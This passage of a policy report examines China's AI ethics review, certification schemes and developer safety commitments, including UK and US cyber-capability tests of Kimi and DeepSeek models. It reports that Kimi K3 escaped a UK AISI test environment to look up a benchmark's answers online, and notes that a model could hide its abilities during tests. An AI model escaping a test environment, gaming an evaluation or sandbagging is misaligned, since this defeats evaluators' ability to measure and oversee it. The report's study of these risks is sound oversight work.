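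The waiver would lose little for a chatbot that might spread propaganda, because filing already tests a service's political answers in detail and a second panel might only repeat the work. The waiver is more worrying for a general-purpose model that is listed because it can influence opinion but can also carry out cyberattacks. Filing would replace a review of the whole project with tests of the model's answers, and those tests do not cover cyberattacks.

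How often the filing process replaces expert review depends on what counts as including ethical requirements in that process. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to respect social morality and ethics, and a lenient official could treat that as enough. A stricter official could ask whether the filing process examined the same risks as an expert panel would. In either case, the developer's committee must still carry out the first review.

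The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs writes that companies must do so. Adding this requirement would be useful because the CAC could then refuse to process a filing from a company that had skipped the review.

### The 2026 pilot

MIIT tested the ethics review system in a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026. The pilot began in regions with national AI innovation zones, including Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong, where most of China's leading developers have their headquarters. According to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), the pilot required companies and research institutions to review their AI work.

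Each province was to nominate one or two cities by 20 May, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The cities were to set up committees and service centres, review real projects and try out certification of ethics management systems. The plan also called for more than five standards, a database of ethics cases and new technical tools. Provincial authorities were to organise at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects.

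The expert reviews matter most for frontier risk because MIIT plans to use them to update the re-examination list. A panel that reviewed a dangerous research agent could show the ministry why the list should cover it. But a province could meet its target by reviewing only a companion chatbot, a driverless bus and a medical device. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the pilot, which suggests that frontier models were not the priority.

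The pilot's incentives may also discourage refusals. MIIT promised successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding. A city can easily count new committees, standards and completed reviews as successes, but a rejected project may look like a lost investment.

There is still little evidence of how the pilot went. MIIT's August update, covered in 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), contained no results, and neither these nor a list of the cities appears to be public yet. The cities were due to report only after the pilot ended. MIIT promoted its approach abroad before receiving their reports. In July it helped launch an international action plan on AI ethics that offers developing countries help with governance, as Xinhua reported in *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026).

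To judge whether the system can stop a project, it would help to know how many projects the committees rejected or suspended, how often expert panels overruled them, and whether any of the projects came from a frontier developer. The number of reviews alone would be little help.

### The gene-edited babies

China's best-known failure of ethics review became public in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited to make the children resistant to HIV. Ethics review was already compulsory for medical research on people, and official guidelines from 2003 prohibited scientists from implanting embryos they had used for research.

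The project had an approval form in the name of a private hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital denied that its ethics committee had met to discuss the project. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that the scientist had forged the ethics papers, raised the money independently and deliberately avoided supervision. As far as they could establish, no committee had weighed the risks. The system failed because people relied on the form without checking it with the committee.

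In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally because China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethics. A Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021.

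The same forgery would be somewhat riskier today. Organisations must register their ethics committees on a national platform, along with each project on the re-examination list within 30 days of its approval, so an official who doubted an approval could look it up. But AI projects outside the list do not need individual entries, so a forged approval for the research agent could easily go unnoticed. The agent would also be easier to hide than a pregnancy, because the developer would need no patients or doctors, only computers it already owns.

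Embryo research now has three controls: a committee reviews the project, outside experts re-examine basic research that alters embryos' genes, and the Criminal Law bans implanting the altered embryos. Frontier AI projects face only committee review and, in some cases, expert re-examination. No specific criminal offence covers training or releasing a model with dangerous abilities, even if the developer deceives or ignores the committee or the experts.

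## Does third-party certification verify safety?

An outside certifier does not report to the developer's managers, so certification could be a stronger check than the developer's own ethics committee. But the AI certificates available in China mostly confirm that a company follows certain procedures, or that a product passes content and security tests. None of their published criteria includes a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, resist shutdown or help someone build a biological weapon.

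### Licences and accreditation

SAMR decides who may issue certifications in China. Its measures on certification bodies (*认证机构管理办法*, 2017, revised 2020) require a certifier to have a licence, an office, at least 3 million yuan in registered capital and at least ten full-time certification staff in the relevant field. A body that certifies products must also be able to test or inspect them. Local market regulators supervise the certifiers in their areas.

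Those requirements are modest for judging frontier AI, because ten auditors who can check a company's risk records may not include anyone who can tell whether a model's answers about viruses are dangerous.

SAMR has not always checked even these conditions before granting a licence. Its 2022 notice on certifiers' licences kept a full review for certifiers that wanted to work in state-run schemes. In other fields, an applicant could sign a commitment that it met the conditions and receive its licence immediately, with an inspection to follow.

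New licensing rules for certifiers came out on 24 September 2026, with a six-month transition period. According to Yicai's *《认证机构资质许可审查通则》发布* (2026), certifiers must appoint a quality director and employ a minimum number of auditors, and product certifiers need stronger testing skills. The rules also set out when SAMR can cancel a licence.

Accreditation is separate from certification. According to 法治网's *193万份有效认证证书全球领跑* (2026), the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) had accredited 24,093 certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies by the end of August 2026, and 1.93 million valid certificates carried its mark. Yicai puts the national total in September at more than 4.32 million certificates, from about 1,190 certifiers. On these figures, only about 45% of Chinese certificates carry the CNAS mark, so a buyer cannot assume that an accreditation body has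 checked the work behind a certificate.

### Compulsory, voluntary and unified schemes

China has three types of certification scheme. One is compulsory certification (CCC), which applies to products on an official list. Companies may not sell or import these products without a certificate. The certification authority's 2023 rules, for example, cover electronic products and their safety accessories. AI models are not on the list.

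In an ordinary voluntary scheme, a company chooses a standard and pays a certifier to check whether it complies. Most AI certificates are of this type. The third type, unified voluntary certification, is also optional, but the state writes one set of rules that every participating certifier must apply.

SAMR issued new trial measures for unified voluntary certification schemes in October 2026. National Business Daily's *健全制度规则 规范质量认证市场秩序* (2026) reports that China had 37 such schemes, with about 2.416 million valid certificates, almost 56% of the national total. The main fields include low-carbon development, equipment manufacturing and services for the public.

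The measures make SAMR responsible for managing the whole system. Other departments can propose schemes, use the certificates in their own policies and help with supervision. Each scheme needs approval and a number in a national series, and the authorities must evaluate its effects. SAMR hopes this will fix two problems: responsibilities are unclear, and policies make little use of certificates.

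The most promising part for AI is a mechanism for piloting certification schemes in new technologies, industries and business models. The April draft, summarised in Lexis China's *SAMR Seeks Comments on Administrative Measures for the Nationwide Unified Voluntary Certification* (2026), also provided for technical committees. MIIT or the CAC could propose a scheme for frontier models, and a committee could try the scheme's tests on a few developers before anyone set a pass mark.

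SAMR put the measures into force on 3 October as an administrative normative document, 新京报 reports. Like the ethics review measures, they cannot create penalties, so SAMR could not use them to punish a developer for refusing to take part.

Other rules could still make a voluntary certificate hard for companies to do without. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law already makes certification one way for a company to qualify to send personal data abroad. The October measures encourage local governments to write supporting policies, and a city could, for example, buy AI services only from certified companies.

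In November, SAMR also announced a competition to develop new certification projects. According to China News Service's *市场监管总局启动高质量认证项目“揭榜挂帅”工作* (2026), SAMR will collect and review proposals, then publish a list of projects for which certifiers can apply. There is an annual limit on the number of projects. Since the plan focuses on modern industry and on combining manufacturing with services, a frontier safety scheme would have to compete with many commercial ones.

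### Management-system certificates

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. The Chinese version, SAMR's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. It came out and took effect on 28 November 2024.

An auditor paid by the organisation checks whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept the records its own procedures require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

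At least one frontier developer has obtained this certificate. On 28 August 2024, the China Quality Certification Centre issued its first to Alibaba Cloud (CQC, 2024), which was then developing Qwen, one of China's leading model families.

DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace software business, followed in 2025 and extended its certification to Wukong, its AI agent platform, in 2026. According to DingTalk, as reported in 中华网's *钉钉悟空通过首个AI管理体系国际认证* (2026), the assessment covered fairness, training data quality, human oversight and transparency, and Wukong also had protections against malicious prompts and model poisoning. The announcement gives no figures for how often these protections fail, and an audit of procedures does not have to produce any.

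Several certifiers sell ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The Swiss company SGS certified the phone maker vivo, according to 美通社's *vivo获颁SGS ISO/IEC 42001认证 智能终端行业AI治理迈入体系化新阶段* (2026). Germany's TÜV SÜD certified an energy company in Guangdong in November 2026, according to 美通社's *TÜV南德授予中能联建ISO/IEC 42001人工智能管理体系认证证书* (2026). The standard has to be general to suit both an energy company and Alibaba Cloud, and it sets no level of hacking skill or biological knowledge at which a model's development must stop.

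Certifiers now have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), which adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Its Japanese edition, JIS Q 42006 (2026), has chapters on impartiality and staff competence. It also has a binding annex on how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering an unrealistically short audit. Alibaba Cloud received its first certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

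Certifiers can also seek accreditation for this work. BSI, a British standards company, was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. In its announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warns of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI benefits from this warning because it sells accredited certification, but the low share of Chinese certificates with a CNAS mark suggests the concern is reasonable.

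### Ethics certificates

The ethics pilot that ended in November 2026 also tested certification of ethics management systems. Certifiers probably check whether a company has a working ethics committee, follows the review procedure and keeps proper records.

The cities began without a settled certification standard. SESEC reports that they used existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI ethics for their reviews, and were to help turn successful practices into standards. There is no public list of certificate holders yet, and it is unclear who would issue certificates after the pilot or how long they would last.

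Third-party certification could help expose weak ethics review. A certifier that read a sample of past decisions might notice that a committee had never rejected anything or had let project leads skip review. But if the certifier checked only that the committee existed and met regularly, a company could pass with a committee that approved every project.

### Test certificates and GB/T 45654

Companies often mention GB/T 45654, the standard used for filing, when they announce certificates for something else. In November 2026 the security company Venustech announced that its AI security gateway had received a test certificate from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute. The gateway sits between users and models and checks for malicious prompts, forbidden content and leaks of sensitive data.

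The announcement *启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证* (中华网, 2026) mentions GB/T 45654 as one of the standards the product follows. The certificate, however, is based on the ministry's technical specification for guardrail products and its general conditions for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. The certificate therefore covers a filter but not the models behind it.

State-backed centres also test models for companies. A joint laboratory in Guangdong, opened in September 2025, has built a bank of about a million test questions, according to 深圳新闻网's *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026). This is far more than the 2,000 questions specified in GB/T 45654. The laboratory's system is used for companies' own assessments, checks during filing and inspections afterwards. Regular inspections could catch a service that became worse after launch.

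However, the question bank helps with frontier risk only if some of its questions cover that risk. The laboratory also needs to keep some questions secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer in general.

At an event in October, 31 Guangdong companies received certificates for filing their generative AI services. The certificates show that the companies completed a regulatory procedure, not that a third party certified their services.

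Shanghai's information security testing and certification centre launched a similar platform in September 2026. 上观新闻's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026) lists automated tests for illegal content, bias and factual errors, and tools that check AI labels, detect deepfakes and audit code. A company gets a test result and suggestions for improvement.

The centre says the platform is at least 95% accurate in judging forbidden output. At 95% accuracy, it would misjudge 50 of 1,000 answers, half as many as the 100 unacceptable answers GB/T 45654 allows.

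### Evaluations by CAICT and other institutes

Research institutes also issue certificates for tests they have designed themselves. CTTL, a laboratory at CAICT, wrote the test method and ran the tests for the "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" it issued to a model from Autohome, a car information and sales platform. The tests covered general abilities, knowledge of cars, the handling of different media, and security and compliance.

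Autohome's customers may find the certificate useful, since they mainly want to know whether the model can answer questions about cars. But when one institute does all three jobs, no outsider checks whether the test was too easy. CTTL also invited car companies to help write future standards, so some of the companies it tests may influence the criteria.

More institutes are entering this market. A data and AI security testing centre opened in Beijing in March 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) lists testing, risk assessment and standards development among the centre's functions. Like the ethics service centres, it may be under pressure to attract companies, because it supports a local district's plans for the AI industry.

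The table compares the four types.

| | Management system | Ethics management system | Test certificate linked to GB/T 45654 | Institute evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | CQC, SGS, TÜV SÜD and others | Not settled | State-backed testing centres | CAICT laboratories and similar bodies |
| **What they examine** | Procedures for managing AI | Probably ethics committees and reviews | Content safety, or a security product | Whatever the institute's method covers |
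| **Who pays** | The client | Not settled | Usually the applicant; some centres offer low-cost public services | Usually the applicant |
| **How long it lasts** | Normally three years, with yearly audits | Not settled | Reliable only for the version tested | Reliable only for the version tested |
| **Does a frontier developer hold one?** | Yes, Alibaba Cloud | None announced | None announced; Venustech's covers a filter | None announced for frontier safety |

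### What a frontier certificate would need

China's existing tests of dangerous abilities come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and they do not lead to a certificate. A certification scheme could adopt them, but it would need to name the exact version of the model, give qualified testers secure access to it and set a result at which the certifier must refuse a certificate.

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can use an organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence, which avoids testing the same thing twice. One certifier could therefore check a developer's procedures, and another could test whether its model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Buyers would see a certification mark only if the developer passed both checks.

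The second certifier would be hard to set up because it would need biologists, security researchers and expensive computers, and would have to keep both the developer's secrets and any dangerous answers the tests produced confidential. Few of China's 1,190 certifiers could do that. The state laboratories are better placed, but they would first need a mandate to test frontier risks.

### How certification fails

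A certifier depends on the companies it judges for business. A client that fails can move to a less strict certifier, and the stricter one then loses money. The low entry requirements make this worse because more certifiers compete for the same clients.

SAMR knows about these problems. In a 2019 notice, issued after a television exposé of certified companies, it told certifiers to look for false conclusions, certificates bought and sold, forged records, superficial audits and auditors who never visited the site. It also warned of clients with "two skins", whose written procedures have little to do with how they work. The notice gives no figures for how common these faults were, but SAMR presumably didn't think they were rare, since it ordered every certifier to look for them.

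The problem persists. Yicai reported in September 2026 that 18 certifiers had given up or lost their licences and that more than 40,000 CCC certificates for power banks were no longer valid. Compared with AI models, power banks are simple products, and a laboratory can check fairly easily whether one catches fire.

An honest audit can also be too narrow, because companies choose which part of the business to certify. DingTalk added Wukong separately, which shows that a certificate need not cover every product a company makes. A developer could certify its customer service but not the team that trains its most powerful models, and buyers who saw only the logo would not know.

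Finally, AI models change quickly. A developer that released a major new model every four months would release nine during a three-year certificate, while the certifier might visit three times, for the first audit and two yearly follow-ups. The certificate could remain valid throughout because it covers the developer's procedures, even if the ninth model had capabilities that nobody anticipated at the first audit.

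### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients pay their auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

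The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, the old system continued. For the other, they made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests deliberate misreporting rather than poor equipment.

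The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of factories differed from the start. But the researchers introduced the changes largely as a package, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish factories on the basis of the reports, so honest auditors might achieve less where nobody acts on what they find.

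### Certificates in Chinese companies

Evidence from China on voluntary certificates has a weaker study design but is closer to the AI case. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 companies in China certified under ISO 9000, the international family of quality-management standards. All had passed an audit, but some followed the standard mainly on paper instead of using it in their daily work.

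How seriously companies took the standard depended largely on whether their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish poor compliance. The survey could not prove cause and effect. It also relied on reports from managers, who had reasons to make their companies look good, so the true gap between paper and practice may have been larger.

More encouragingly, McGuire (2014) found in *The Effect of ISO 14001 on Environmental Regulatory Compliance in China* that certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved Chinese manufacturers' compliance with environmental regulation. The certified companies already had legal limits to meet, and better management could help them do so.

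Neither condition holds for frontier risk. China has no legal limit on a model's ability to help with weapons, so better management cannot help a company meet one. Customers have little reason to monitor dangers that mostly threaten other people.

### Which remedies China has adopted

China's 2026 reforms make certifiers more accountable but do not change their basic incentive, because clients still choose and pay them. The table compares the reforms with the changes in Gujarat.

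| Change in Gujarat | Position in China |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Not adopted |
| Fixed payment from a central fund | Not adopted; model contracts include a list of fees |
| Independent repeat measurements | Regulators supervise certifiers, and Guangdong tests AI services again after filing |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Not adopted; SAMR publicly flags certifiers that have broken the rules |

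According to Securities Times' *市场监管总局部署认证信息报送和认证证书查询管理改革* (2026), a September 2026 reform requires each certifier to let the public check its certificates free of charge and in real time. People can also search SAMR's website for certificates issued under official certification rules. Under the reform, the site flags certifiers that have received penalties or have problems with their licences. This helps buyers avoid a bad certifier only if a regulator has already found a problem with it.

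In November, SAMR published model contracts for voluntary certification. TMTPost's *市场监管总局发布《自愿性认证合同汇编（示范文本）》* (2026) reports that they cover management systems, services and products. The contracts set out how certifiers carry out follow-up audits, when clients must report major changes and harmful incidents, and when certifiers suspend or withdraw certificates. Four annexes contain the scope of certification, the fees, a confirmation that the client has noticed the most important terms, and a pledge of honesty and impartiality.

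The rules on changes could be useful for AI. A contract could define every new frontier model, or any large increase in a model's hacking ability, as a major change that suspends the certificate until the certifier has tested the model. But SAMR offers the contracts only for reference, and a developer in a hurry could look for a certifier with looser terms.

A common rule for all certifiers would remove that option. SAMR already has one for quality management, the *质量管理体系认证规则* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026 and covers certification from application and contract to follow-up audits and recertification. SAMR could write a similar rule for AI that set a minimum scope and required a new audit after each major model.

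Some lessons from Gujarat would be easy to apply to AI. Repeating a chatbot test costs a regulator much less than sending engineers to a factory chimney, and China has so few frontier developers that a central fund for their audits would be cheap. The small number of developers may also make the fund more necessary, because a certifier that lost one large client could lose much of its income from auditing frontier AI.

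Other lessons are harder to apply. Engineers know how to measure smoke, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a model would help a terrorist. If a model hides its abilities during tests, even an honest auditor could repeat the measurement and get the same wrong answer. Developers can also decline a voluntary certificate if they dislike the auditor assigned to them, unless the CAC makes the certificate part of filing or large customers require it.

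SAMR could use its new trial mechanism to find out whether the Gujarat reforms work for AI. There are too few frontier developers for a good experiment, but Guangdong alone has 195 models on file. The authorities could assign testers at random to half of these models and pay those testers from a public fund, while the developers of the other half choose and pay their own. The authorities could then retest all the models with secret questions.

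## Have developers changed what they do?

Chinese developers have made many safety promises since 2024 but have published little evidence of whether they keep them. The clearest change in conduct came in October 2026, when Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training before releasing the weights. China's AI standards, ethics measures and certification schemes did not require this. British testers found that the model could still break into a simulated company network.

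### The Alliance commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body linked to CAICT. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the signatories, and Tencent also signed. The companies promised to assess the safety of models and services before making them public and to fix security flaws and other risks promptly. They also promised to keep testing throughout a model's life. This includes red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and checks on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

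A company could keep all of these promises without testing for any frontier risk. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public already does a safety assessment before release by running the GB/T 45654 tests needed to file it. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote do not name a dangerous ability to test for or a result that should delay a release.

Companies updated the alliance's commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the new text addresses frontier risk more directly. It calls for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and for preventing abuse in high-risk settings. According to Zhang and colleagues, five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed this version.

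Elmgren and colleagues point out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A reader commented under their article that this was misleading, because the second document was the alliance's plan for future work and companies had not yet been asked to sign it. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed on a CAICT website that same month how they were carrying out the first commitments. The claim that companies had not been asked to sign is hard to reconcile with the five new signatories. Because these accounts conflict, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it lost interest.

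The disclosures, the main published follow-up, are the companies' own accounts of their work. DeepSeek has reportedly gone further and tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, but it did not publish the results. A company that tests in private may well be safer than one that does not test, but customers, rivals and foreign governments cannot tell the two apart.

### The Seoul commitments

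The commitments that companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are more demanding. Each company promised to publish a document, now usually called a frontier safety policy, that sets out which severe risks it will assess, the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The policies were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

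Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments at the summit, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

More recent evidence covers only one of the three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had not published a safety framework. Neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul. China's nearest equivalent is the voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

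Publishing a policy does not guarantee that a company will follow it. The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. But outsiders noticed because the earlier pledges were public. If Z.ai has an internal threshold and quietly raises it, nobody outside the company will know.

### Grades and disclosures

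The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the three Chinese companies next to Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade.

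| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks. Both got a C- in that category, a higher grade than Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral received.

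This is roughly what one would expect if companies worked hardest on what Chinese regulators check. The reviewers write that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. They also criticise the companies for leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity".

The grades did not improve as China added standards and ethics rules. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. But OpenAI and xAI also fell, and the institute added two indicators, one of them on military use, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company became less careful.

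The index also partly measures openness, because a company that keeps its tests secret gets little credit for them. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Moonshot is not in the index.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured openness more directly, in a count that includes Moonshot. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine results (1.1%) were available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

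The percentage is low partly because of what SemiAnalysis counted. Releases from 2021 predate every tool discussed here, and 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor models that few people would expect to come with a safety report. A yearly figure for each company's strongest model would be more informative, as would the same count for American companies. Even so, nine results published before launch is very few for an industry whose leading companies promised in 2024 to assess their models before release. They may have kept that promise without publishing their results, since it does not require them to publish anything.

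### Tests of the models

CAICT has tested Chinese models for at least one frontier risk. In a November 2025 report, it evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. The models are now more than a year old, so the ratings are weak evidence about the companies' current products. CAICT could test the successors of the two high-risk models in the same way to find out whether their developers had responded.

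Foreign governments have tested newer models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind American models. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private, put it about eight months behind. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated scores of 32% for V4 Pro, 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek has since released V4.1-Flash, so these scores are out of date.

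CAISI measured V4 Pro's abilities, not the safeguards that DeepSeek had built. Its joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covered both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- **Exploits.** The model had to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in hacking a month earlier. It never reached the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target, which the best models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
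- **A simulated company network.** The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, though those safeguards stay on in the public versions.

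The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 more reliable in long hacking sessions than earlier open-weight models. K3 still trailed the American models, but a low score does not show that a developer was cautious. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, could explain the gap because it may pass on some skills better than others.

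Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold. This does not show whether developers changed their practices either, because the rise could reflect fewer precautions or simply more capable systems. No government test of Qwen as recent as those of DeepSeek and Kimi appears to be public.

### Moonshot's filter

On 23 October 2026, three months after K3, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and its programming interface. The company announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The model kept its general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

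Moonshot also measured the effect. It compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models on the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
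| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot released the weights in November. Removing the data was a better choice for an open model than teaching it to refuse, because users with the weights can train refusals away with fairly little computing power, while restoring missing knowledge takes suitable data and more computing power. Moonshot's published comparison is also unusual because it lets outsiders see what a precaution achieved. Most developers report only what their finished model can do.

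### How much risk did the filter remove?

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The effect looks smaller when measured against K3. The new model gained 47.7 percentage points on its predecessor and would have gained 57.2 without the filter, so the filter reduced the gain by about a sixth.

Part of the explanation is probably that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's ability to find and repair bugs, which is much of what a model needs to exploit them. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from what most customers need. Another, simpler reason may be that Moonshot started from K3's weights, since Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. In that case, Moonshot could filter only the new material and not what K3 had already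 learned.

UK AISI then tested the released model on three new simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5, a restricted-access model from Anthropic dating from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to be meaningful. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 did not finish. Neither model got through the most difficult network, although two OpenAI models had done so.

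Kimi did not refuse any task, and the testers did not need to trick or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, so a somewhat lower success rate would hardly stop a criminal, who could afford to try again. However, no staff defended the simulated networks, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company.

Moonshot arguably achieved its stated aim, since stronger closed models exist and the release did not move the absolute frontier. But the risk of misuse depends most on the capabilities people can use without monitoring, and the release did raise those. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, and found that this gap had broadly held. If the filter had seriously held Kimi back, one might have expected the gap to widen.

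Testing the unfiltered version on UK AISI's networks would help show how much difference the filter made. If that version completed the hardest network, the filter kept a substantially more dangerous model off the internet. If it performed about the same as the released model, the filter did little beyond lowering the score on Moonshot's own test.

### What prompted it?

Several things happened to Moonshot and around it in the months before the release:

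- In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.
- Later that month the British and American testers reported that K3's safeguards did not stop hacking.
- In August K3 got out of a test environment at UK AISI to look for a benchmark's answers online.
- In September TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, with much more on cyberattacks.
- In mid-October China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

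A regulator might treat publishing open weights as an export, because anyone abroad can download them. But the draft export controls could explain Moonshot's decision to use the filter only if the company knew of them well in advance. Baptista reports that the draft came out only a week before the release, and Moonshot had to decide what to leave out before it trained the model. The draft may still have encouraged Moonshot to publicise the filter.

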